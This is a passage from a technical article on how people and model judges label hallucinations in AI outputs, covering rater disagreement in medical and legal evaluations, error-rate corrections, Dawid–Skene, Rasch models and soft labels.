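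This task leaves little room for opinion, because a symptom is usually either in the record or not. The records were also short, averaging 575 tokens (perhaps 400 words). Working in pairs may have helped too, because one physician can catch the other's mistakes before anyone compares the labels. The physicians would probably have disagreed more if they had also needed to judge whether the model's medical reasoning was sound.

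The discharge notes required much broader judgements. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, had nine physicians score 150 model-written notes on nine qualities, including accuracy, usefulness, succinctness and freedom from hallucinations, and then added up each physician's scores. A physician who found an invented drug but liked the layout could give the same total as one who found no inventions but thought the note too long. The low alpha doesn't show how well the physicians would have agreed on hallucinations alone.

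The similarity of the notes may also have lowered alpha, which tends to be low when items differ little in quality. Median totals for the five systems that wrote the notes were between 28 and 33 on a scale from 9 to 45. The physicians did share some preferences. When two of them compared the same two systems, they preferred the same one 62–74% of the time, depending on the pair of physicians, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

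Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, resolved most of the medical disagreement before rating began. Two specialists independently diagnosed 200 teaching cases. They agreed on 193 and discussed the other seven until they had one reference diagnosis for each case. The raters then only had to compare each model's diagnosis with the reference.

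Two raters still disagreed on 26 of 600 responses, but 20 of these disagreements were about synonyms or closely related terms. For example, pathologists have called the same jaw lesion both an "odontogenic keratocyst" and a "keratocystic odontogenic tumour". Without the disputes over terms, agreement would have been 99%. A better list of names could have settled most of the disagreements, so most of them don't show that radiologists interpret these cases differently.

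These comparisons involve different doctors and different texts, so the difference in questions may not explain the whole gap. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, though of emotional support rather than factual error. The same three experts rated the same replies on the same three-point scale. Their agreement, measured by median weighted kappa, was 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences and 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. Raters can point to a question in the text, but they have to infer whether a reply communicates understanding.

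### HealthBench and missing context

A yes-or-no scale doesn't guarantee high agreement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians judged whether a model's response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the labels were "met", this implies a kappa of only about 0.36, close to the alpha for the discharge notes.

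Differences in how strict individual physicians are explain little of this, accounting for 2.4% of the variation in labels. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case, but this overstates the disagreement because their calculation has no separate term for the quality of each response. If both physicians pass one response and fail another, the 81.8% includes that difference too. The disagreement rate implies that differences between physicians judging the same case make up roughly 60% of the variation.

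Some of that 60% may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently a second time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies again. For cases of atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

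In a separate process, physicians tagged some of the HealthBench prompts for possible causes of uncertainty: missing information, ambiguous wording or a question that medicine hasn't settled.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Unsettled medical question only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

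When a question leaves out context, raters may disagree because they make different assumptions about what's missing. If someone asks about a rash without giving the patient's age, one physician may picture a toddler and another a healthy adult, so they'll expect the model to give different advice. Asking for the age could resolve the dispute without any new medical research.

More surprisingly, unsettled medical questions caused no extra disagreement. This may be because physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a response should describe the uncertainty, and so agree on how to label the response.

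The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The criteria may also account for part of the gap between prompts. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of criteria about seeking context, and physicians may find it hard to judge whether a response asked for enough information, whatever the prompt.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, suggests that physicians can disagree about how explicit a response must be. Two groups of physicians each checked responses from 23 model runs on 250 cases, using up to 30 criteria per response. Agreement was substantial overall but uneven. The disputed responses were often plausible but didn't explicitly state something, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency or which patients shouldn't take a drug. If a response advises the patient to "seek help if it gets worse", one physician may count that as a warning about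 emergencies, while another wants the symptoms listed.

### Whether experts can explain their own standards

If experts apply different standards, one remedy is to have them write those standards down. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions help a model imitate an expert. AI systems generated business proposals from patents, and nine experts scored them on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The experts later filled in questionnaires about their background, criteria and reasons for particular scores.

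The researchers then edited the parameters of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make it score like each expert. When they added the expert's stated criteria to the background information, the share of the model's scores that exactly matched the expert's fell for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points. Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgement is partly tacit, meaning experts can't fully put it into words.

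That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalising. The model matched only 18% of scores before editing, so it may have been too weak to use a good description. A stronger test would give one expert's criteria to another and check whether their scores became more alike.

In the same paper, experts scored some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one, so no written standard could predict both sets of scores exactly. However, these percentages could come from as few as eight scores, and a one-point change in a rating of innovativeness is less troubling than a reversed verdict on whether a date is false. Still, to measure how much two experts really differ, a project also needs to measure how much each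 expert's own scores vary when they rate the same item again.

### The dispute over AI legal research tools

In 2024, researchers and two large legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, disagreed publicly about how often legal research tools hallucinate. The tools search a database of legal documents and use a language model to write an answer from what they find. The publishers had promoted this technique as a way to avoid hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions and scored the answers by hand.

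In one study, an answer counted as hallucinated if it was false, or if it was true but cited a source that didn't support it. The study's example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated |
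| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated |

This rule differs from both faithfulness and factual correctness. The answer citing *Miranda* is true, so it would pass a test of factual correctness that looked only at the legal conclusion. An answer that accurately repeats a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction would pass a test of faithfulness, but it fails under this rule because that case isn't the governing law. The researchers also consider a bad citation worse than none, because an answer without a citation makes no false statement about a source.

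The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of practical guidance. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the right tool for researching primary law, such as cases and statutes, was its Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, not Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without saying that it was about the Westlaw tool. According to a LawSites article reposted by Practice Source, the researchers replied that the company had refused their repeated requests for access to that tool.

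Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool in late May. The published paper includes those results and links the executive's claim to the right product. The objection was reasonable, but the Westlaw tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, roughly twice the rate of the other two tools. It was accurate on 42%, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI and 19% for Ask Practical Law AI, which scored low mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete.

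Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports that, according to Thomson Reuters, its internal testing found about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it". Counting incomplete answers as accurate would raise the Stanford researchers' figure only to 67%. The rest of the gap must come from different questions, different labels or mistakes by one side. The researchers included some unusual questions, such as 22 with a false premise, but they also found high hallucination rates on general legal questions. Because Thomson Reuters' test was internal, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

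Part of the dispute was about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true if "hallucination-free" means only that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, under that definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be "hallucination-free".

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) for replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only an invented case or fact. He accepts that customers may worry just as much about a real case that is wrong for the question as about an invented one. Both sides would therefore presumably call the *Miranda* citation a mistake.

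Experts disagree about how much harm a bad reference does when the answer is otherwise correct. Dahn considers the risk low because a lawyer will notice the error when reading the case. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Someone could test this by giving lawyers answers with planted citation errors and recording how many they catch. Dahn reports that lawyers told the company they would always check the sources, but they may not always do so in practice.

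Dahn also objects that a yes-or-no error rate ignores the benefits of a long, nuanced answer with one minor mistake. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were equally likely in every word, cutting Westlaw's answers to 219 words would reduce its hallucination rate from 33% to about 22%. This crude estimate suggests that length explains much of the difference between the two tools' rates.

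Good agreement between raters couldn't have resolved the dispute over definitions. A fourth labeller, who had only the written rules, gave the same label as the original raters to 41 of 48 answers (kappa 0.77), but the rules may still not measure what lawyers care about. The researchers' rule seems more useful than a definition limited to invented cases if someone intends to cite the case in court. A lawyer looking for a quick overview might reasonably want false statements and bad citations reported separately.

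### Disagreement as noise or as information

When experts disagree, a project can choose one label or keep the differing labels. The argument for choosing one treats disagreement as noise. It assumes that each item has a single right label, so any other label is a mistake, and that different raters' mistakes are mostly unrelated, so they tend to cancel out when the project combines the labels.

Several researchers argue that disagreement between raters can be informative. Aroyo and Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), trace it to ambiguous content and vague guidelines as well as to differences between raters. Plank, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), treats variation as a property of labelling tasks themselves. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), show that a majority vote can erase important differences between raters. Their argument assumes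 that some items have more than one defensible label, that the way raters split depends on the item and on who the raters are, and that a single label discards this information.

Borgohain and Mariathas note that this literature has mostly studied subjective tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic. Hallucination labels are a harder test of its claims because many concern plain facts.

Suppose a model writes that the US Supreme Court decided *Obergefell* in 2013, and three of five lawyers flag the date. The case was decided in 2015, so the two who didn't flag it are wrong. A soft label of 60% would record how many lawyers noticed the error, not how false the date is. The noise view correctly assumes that there is one correct label, but its assumption that raters' mistakes are unrelated could still fail. The court decided another major same-sex marriage case, *United States v. Windsor*,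 in 2013, so several lawyers might confuse the two and outvote a colleague who had looked up the date.

When a treatment is contested, however, physicians can disagree without either side being mistaken. If a model writes that antibiotics are a better first treatment than surgery for uncomplicated appendicitis, one physician may agree because antibiotics can spare the patient an operation, while another may disagree because some patients will need the operation later anyway. The majority view could depend on how many surgeons are in the group, so a single label would hide a real disagreement. If the physicians were instead asked whether current evidence establishes the claim, those on both sides might agree that it doesn't and flag the model's certainty. The HealthBench result for unsettled questions suggests that this kind of agreement is possible.

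Experts who know the same facts can still disagree about whether a simplification is misleading. Under one of the laws in Curran and colleagues' study, a Californian landlord has 21 days after a tenant leaves to return what remains of the deposit, with an itemised statement of anything kept. Suppose a model says only that the landlord "must return your deposit within 21 days". One lawyer accepts this because the deadline is right, and another flags it because tenants will expect the full amount. Nobody can say which lawyer is mistaken until the project specifies the reader and how much misunderstanding it will accept. The project could measure the misunderstanding by showing tenants the sentence and asking how much money they would expect back, but if 30% expected too much, the lawyers could still disagree about whether that is too many.

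All three examples could produce the same three-to-two split as the items in the SHROOM competition. In HealthBench, exactly two physicians rated 94% of cases, so most disagreements had no majority. A short note of each rater's reason would often be more useful than a third vote. The reasons "wrong year", "surgery is safer" and "tenants will expect the full amount" call for different responses, even if every rater ticked the same box.

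## Calculating error rates and combining labels when raters differ in skill

Recording each rater's reason helps settle individual items, but calculating an error rate still requires reducing many conflicting labels to one number. Counting flags, or taking a majority vote on each item, treats every rater as equally good at finding errors. Methods that account for differences in skill require other assumptions.

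### From the true error rate to the observed one

The formula that linked Clinician 2's flags to the true share of wrong referrals applies to any yes-or-no label:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A reported error rate includes both the errors that raters catch and the correct answers that they flag by mistake. If 20% of a model's answers contain an error, two groups of raters could therefore report very different rates.

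| Raters | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.90 | 0.95 | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| Weaker | 0.20 | 0.98 | 4% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The weaker raters are realistic, since first-pass raters in *Beyond Majority Vote* found only about a fifth of the errors. The stronger raters come close to the true error rate partly by luck, because the 2 points of errors they miss offset half of the 4 points of false alarms they add. Nearly a fifth of their flags are wrong.

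*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters report the correct error rate only when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), where their false alarms and missed errors cancel exactly. Raters overstate rates below this point and understate rates above it. The point is 33% for the stronger raters and about 2% for the weaker ones.

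### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows the raters' skill can run the formula backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20% for the stronger raters and (0.056 − 0.02) / 0.18 = 20% for the weaker ones.

A rater's skill is never known exactly, so a project has to estimate it from a calibration set, a sample of items whose true labels are known. If the weaker raters' specificity is really 0.98 but the calibration set puts it at 0.95, the corrected rate falls to 4%. If the estimate is 1.00, the corrected rate rises to 28%. The same errors in estimating specificity would move the stronger raters' result only to 17% or 22%. The weaker raters' result changes more because the denominator, sensitivity + specificity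 − 1 (Youden's J), is 0.18 for them and 0.85 for the stronger raters, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator.

The approximate standard error of the corrected rate shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes:

standard error = √[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / J

Here o is the observed rate among n items, p is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and false items in the calibration set. With 1,000 rated items and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 false items, the 95% interval is about 15% to 25% for the stronger raters and 3% to 37% for the weaker ones. Lee and colleagues add small-sample adjustments, which extend the weaker raters' interval down to zero.

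When errors are fairly rare, the specificity term usually matters most, because a small change in the false-alarm rate affects so many correct items. For the stronger raters, it contributes about eight times as much variance as the sensitivity term. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using a small initial pilot, such as ten items of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining calibration labels.

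Published attempts show the correction failing in the ways the formula predicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether products and films that language models recommended were in a given catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker with a sensitivity of about 0.2. It flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover errors from zero flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a better-founded example. It measured sensitivity on 70 items and specificity on 94, then redrew both estimates 10,000 times so that the final intervals included the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity.

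The calibration items also have to resemble the real ones. If the weaker raters catch 60% of the errors planted for calibration but only 20% of natural errors, correcting their reported error rate of 5.6% gives about 6%, which is about a third of the true rate of 20%.

### When rater errors change which model looks best

Many readers care less about the exact rate than about which model has the lower one. Whether rater errors affect the ranking depends on whether raters are equally skilled on every model's output. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

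observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for all models, the measured error rate is a straight-line function of the true rate. The models stay in the same order as long as J is positive, but the gaps between them shrink. True rates of 10% and 30% become 13.5% and 30.5% with the stronger raters, and 3.8% and 7.4% with the weaker ones. The weaker raters reduce a 20-point difference to under 4 points, which a small sample could easily hide or reverse by chance.

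Raters can rank models in the wrong order if they are better at finding one model's errors than another's. Suppose raters catch 90% of a blunt model's errors and 40% of a smooth model's, with a specificity of 0.95 for both. If the blunt model is wrong 20% of the time and the smooth one 30%, the raters will report error rates of 22% and 15.5%, making the worse model look better. Similarly, in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers flagged fewer errors in assertive texts, although the researchers found more.

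*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a careless correction can make this worse. The judges were models rather than people, but the algebra is the same. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions, but one judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. That judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of skill figures for both models made Gemma appear 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

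Measuring the judge's skill separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts with human labels for a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge's labels only to refine that estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true lead. When comparing models, it is sensible to check the raters' skill on each model's outputs and to withdraw the comparison if J is close to zero for either model.

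### Two evaluations that changed when others repeated them

Few evaluations are repeated with a second set of raters, so researchers rarely learn how much a result depends on who did the rating. In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2022 evaluation of 300 computer-written definitions of scientific terms, 100 from each of three systems. Two raters said whether each definition contained factually incorrect information and scored the severity of any error from 1 to 4. The new raters were doctoral students in psychology.

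| System | Flagged by both, 2022 | Flagged by both, 2025 | Flagged by at least one, 2022 | Flagged by at least one, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

In the table, the SVM reranker was clearly the most accurate of the three systems in 2022, but there was no clear difference among them in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Florescu and colleagues' statement that the general trends about which systems make more errors were broadly maintained. Stricter rating overall can't explain the change, because the error rate for DExperts went down.

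One explanation is that the new raters had a J near zero, so their flags had little to do with whether a definition was false. They spent about three hours on the task, or 36 seconds per definition, half the time the researchers had allowed. But their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 (0.59 in the original), so they weren't flagging at random. They must have been reacting to something they both noticed that was equally common in all three systems. It may have been incompleteness or slight inaccuracy, since the raters said in their feedback that definitions with these flaws were hard to grade.

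Florescu and colleagues also gave the 174 medical definitions to two medical students and the 42 physics definitions to two people trained in physics. Alpha rose to 0.68 for medicine and 0.79 for physics. The medical result is fairly solid, with disagreement on about 14% of definitions, compared with 24% for the psychologists on the full set. The physics result is fragile. Judging by the percentages, both raters flagged 39 of the 42 definitions and disagreed on one, and one more disagreement would have cut alpha to 0.48. We also don't know how the psychologists did on these subsets alone, so some of the gain may come from the definitions rather than the raters' expertise. Severity scores stayed inconsistent, with alphas of 0.51 and 0.37, and nobody checked whether the experts' verdicts were correct.

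Ehud Reiter, who studies computer-generated language, describes a worse case in *A bad way to measure hallucination*. Raters checked sentences from a basketball report against the match data and counted the incorrect facts. One sentence said that the Warriors pulled away in the end by outscoring the Nuggets 42–25 in the last 12 minutes. It contains three errors: the score in that period was 25–25, neither team outscored the other, and the Warriors lost the game. Several teams ran the same protocol on reports written by people.

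| Study | Raters | Errors per four-sentence extract |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Crowd workers | 0.07 |
| First repeat | Crowd workers | 0.66 |
| Second repeat | Crowd workers | 1.525 |
| Second repeat, on a subset | Colleagues and students | 0.0625 |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. Reiter estimates from a more careful study of the same collection that the true figure is about 0.5. If so, the original raters missed most of the errors, while at least two-thirds of the "errors" in the highest count were false alarms. The academics' figure could be based on very few errors (a single error in 16 extracts would produce it), but it doesn't suggest that educated raters automatically notice more errors.

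Reiter suspects that raters didn't know whether a misleading phrase such as "pull away" counted as an error, that some were careless, and that counting errors is less reliable than marking each one in the text. He helped develop a rival protocol that uses marking, so he isn't neutral, but a 24-fold range is strong evidence on its own.

### Where majority voting fails

Researchers often collect several labels for each item and take the majority, hoping to cancel out individual raters' mistakes. The mathematical basis is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and they vote independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

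Raters who catch only a fifth of the errors don't meet that condition on the items that contain errors. With three such raters, the chance that at least two flag a given error is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, compared with 20% for one rater alone. With five raters, the majority catches only 6%. Flagging an item if any of the three raters flags it would catch 49% of the errors, but it would also wrongly flag 6% of the correct items.

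Majority voting also discards what a project knows about individual raters. Suppose that two weaker raters call an answer correct and one stronger rater calls it an error. The majority verdict is "correct". To find the probability that the answer is actually wrong, multiply the 20% prior (the share of errors before anyone has looked) by the chance of these three labels in each case:

- If the answer is an error: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.115
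- If the answer is correct: 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.038

The probability of an error is 0.115 / (0.115 + 0.038), or about 75%. The stronger rater's flag is strong evidence of an error, and the lack of flags from the weaker raters is only weak evidence against one because they miss most errors.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

That calculation needs each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and most projects don't have them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate them without any known answers. Their problem was that several doctors had recorded a patient's history differently and nobody had the true version. For yes-or-no labels, the algorithm works like this:

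1. Give each item a starting probability of being an error, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were true labels, and estimate the overall error rate and every rater's sensitivity and specificity. An item with a probability of one-third counts as a third of an error and two-thirds of a correct item.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate each item's probability, as in the example with three raters.
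4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This looks circular, but the pattern of agreement really does contain information about skill. If raters make their mistakes independently, the share of items that two of them both flag exceeds the chance level by:

true rate × (1 − true rate) × J of one rater × J of the other

Among 1,000 items, a stronger and a weaker rater would share about 12 flags by chance, but on average they share 37. Two weaker raters would share 3 by chance, but they share 8. After subtracting chance overlap, the weaker rater shares about five times as many flags with the stronger rater (25) as with the other weaker one (5), which is roughly the ratio of the stronger rater's skill to the weaker one's (0.85 to 0.18). Three raters are enough to work out everyone's skill this way, provided that most of them are better than guessing.

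Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a rater who answers at random has no influence on the result, and that a biased rater can still be informative because the algorithm estimates how their labels relate to the true ones. They tested it on a task in which raters chose the dictionary sense of a word, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. For 42 of the 45 words, 80% of the final labels had a probability above 0.99. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a label from a trained student. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who were better at recognising one category than the other. With three raters per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79%.

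### When raters miss the same errors

The simulation satisfied the algorithm's central assumption, stated in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Under this assumption, when an answer is wrong, one rater's failure to notice doesn't affect the chance that another rater notices. Raters with the same gaps in their knowledge violate it because they tend to miss the same errors.

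In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong. A specialist catches 180 of the errors and wrongly flags 40 correct answers. Two generalists each flag only the 40 most obvious errors, all of which the specialist also catches.

| Who flagged the answer | Answers | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters | 40 | 40 |
| Only the specialist | 180 | 140 |
| Nobody | 780 | 20 |

Dawid–Skene starts by giving each of the 180 answers in the middle row a one-third probability of being wrong. Because the generalists always agree with each other, the algorithm raises its estimates of their accuracy and lowers its estimate of the specialist's specificity. The probability for those 180 answers falls to 23% after one round, then to 13%, 5%, 1% and eventually zero. The algorithm ends up estimating that the error rate is 4%, that both generalists are perfect, and that the specialist raised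 180 false alarms. The true error rate is 20%, and 78% of those 180 answers are wrong.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the wrong explanation fits these labels exactly. If the generalists' misses had been independent, they would have shared about 8 flags among the errors instead of 40, and the algorithm can only attribute the surplus to skill. Someone outside the group has to check some items. A careful review of 20 items that only the specialist flagged would find about 16 real errors, enough to reject the algorithm's result.

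Passonneau and Carpenter saw shared misses in practice, in a project where raters marked names in text and tended to overlook the same difficult ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem for model judges with a formula for the effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Kohli had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Combining the votes with Dawid–Skene gave 70.7% accuracy, slightly below the 72.0% from taking the models' majority vote, though Dawid–Skene did slightly better than majority vote on another dataset.

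Kohli estimates that ten human labels provide as much information as four to six independent ones. This estimate is probably too high for a typical rating project, because he drew the labels at random from a large pool, while a project may hire all its raters from one hospital or one course.

### Models of strictness

Sometimes the problem is simpler: different people rated different models, and some of them were stricter. The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s from Georg Rasch's work on exam scores, estimates strictness and removes it. In a simple version for flags:

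log-odds of a flag = how error-prone the model is + how error-prone the prompt is + how strict the rater is

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a flag to the probability of no flag. Each part is called a "facet", and a project can add more, such as the rating session.

Suppose a lenient rater flags 10% of Model A's answers and a strict rater flags 20% of Model B's. Both also rated a shared set of answers, and the strict rater's odds of flagging those were three times as high. Model B's odds of being flagged by the strict rater are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Dividing by three gives 0.083, or a probability of about 8%. If the prompts were equally hard, the lenient rater would have flagged about 8% of Model B's answers, compared with 10% of Model A's, so Model B is probably better. Without the shared answers, nobody could tell whether Model B's higher flag rate came from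 a stricter rater or a worse model, so it is worth paying raters to label some of the same answers even when the overlap seems wasteful.

A Rasch model doesn't measure whether ratings are correct. If a "strict" rater flags more errors because they know more, the model will remove the effect of their extra knowledge along with that of their strictness. The basic model also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict on every part of the scale, which wasn't true of the clinicians in the study by Gaber and colleagues. Versions with separate thresholds for each rater can handle this, but they need more labels. Adjusting for strictness would change little in HealthBench, where physicians disagreed mostly for other reasons.

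### Repeating the same ratings

Having each rater label some items twice helps to separate slips from real differences of opinion. If raters change their own label on 10% of items, two people with identical views would also disagree on about 10%. When the actual disagreement between them is 15%, a short calculation gives the share d of items on which their settled views differ:

0.15 = 0.10 × (1 − d) + 0.90 × d

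The answer is about 6%. Most of the disagreement would then be noise, and asking raters to slow down would help more than further discussion of the guidelines. The calculation assumes that slips are random and that raters don't remember their first answer, so the repeats need to be some time apart.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) came close to such a test. In the study, 33 students judged the quality of model responses at two different times, once by scoring each response separately and once by choosing the better of two. The students agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other. A student's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores 60% of the time (kappa 0.50), while two different students expressed the same preference 54–59% of the time (kappa about 0.4).

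Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as evidence that few items are ambiguous under all conditions. It may be, but with two raters per item, random mistakes would also change which items are disputed from one round to the next. The two explanations can't be separated because the format changed between rounds. Judging "quality" is also less clear-cut than judging whether a date is wrong.

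If a benchmark publishes combined labels, reliability should be measured on those labels. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) points out that combined ratings are more reliable than individual ones, and proposes measuring agreement between two whole panels. Under the usual assumptions, if a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of five raters has a reliability of about 0.77. A low alpha between individuals may therefore understate the reliability of a dataset's combined labels. However, panels that share a blind spot will make the same mistakes, so they can agree closely on wrong labels.

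### Comparing groups of raters

Agreement within a group doesn't show whether another group would give the same labels. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extend Cohen's kappa to this question by comparing only pairs of raters from different groups:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups / expected disagreement between groups)

They tested it on judgements of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

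| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, raters in each city agreed reasonably well among themselves but not at all with those in the other city. A project that hired raters in only one city would have missed this disagreement. The last column is cross-kappa divided by the square root of the product of the two within-group kappas, which accounts for noise within each group. Raters within both cities agreed poorly about awe, so its low cross-kappa mostly reflects a hard task, and the two cities were more alike than it suggests.

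Wong and colleagues recommend having trusted raters, such as medical experts, label a random part of a crowdsourced dataset and then calculating the normalised figure. This would show when raters agree with each other but not with specialists, like the two generalists from earlier who agreed perfectly because both found only the four obvious errors out of ten. Two specialists who found all ten would also have a kappa of 1, but the cross-kappa between the pairs would be about 0.55. The measure treats both groups alike, so it would not show which pair was right.

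### Soft labels and how to score them

A project can also keep the share of raters who flagged each item instead of choosing a single verdict. Scoring a detector against these soft labels rewards different behaviour from scoring it against the majority. Suppose raters split three to two in favour of "hallucination", as they often did in the SHROOM competition, and one detector gives the item a 60% probability of being a hallucination while another gives it 95%. Lower scores are better in every row.

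| Scoring method | Detector answers 60% | Detector answers 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from majority label (1) | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Squared distance from soft label (0.6) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy with soft label | 0.67 | 1.23 |

Cross-entropy is the average penalty over the five raters, where each penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the detector gave to that rater's answer. The penalty is large when the detector confidently disagrees with a rater. The confident detector scores better under the majority label but worse under both soft scores.

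Soft labels need more raters than most projects have. If three of five raters flag an item, the share of similar raters who would flag it could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%. The problem is worse when raters mark passages instead of whole answers, because they can also disagree about where an error begins and ends. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a competition in which systems had to locate hallucinations in 14 languages, reports high disagreement of this kind.

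In the example with two weaker raters and one stronger one, the soft label is 33%, although the probability of an error is about 75%. A detector trained on the soft label would learn to reproduce the weaker raters' misses. Such a detector would suit a developer who wants to know how many readers will object to an answer, but someone checking drug doses needs the probability of an error.

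## Making judgements consistent through instructions, evidence and adjudication

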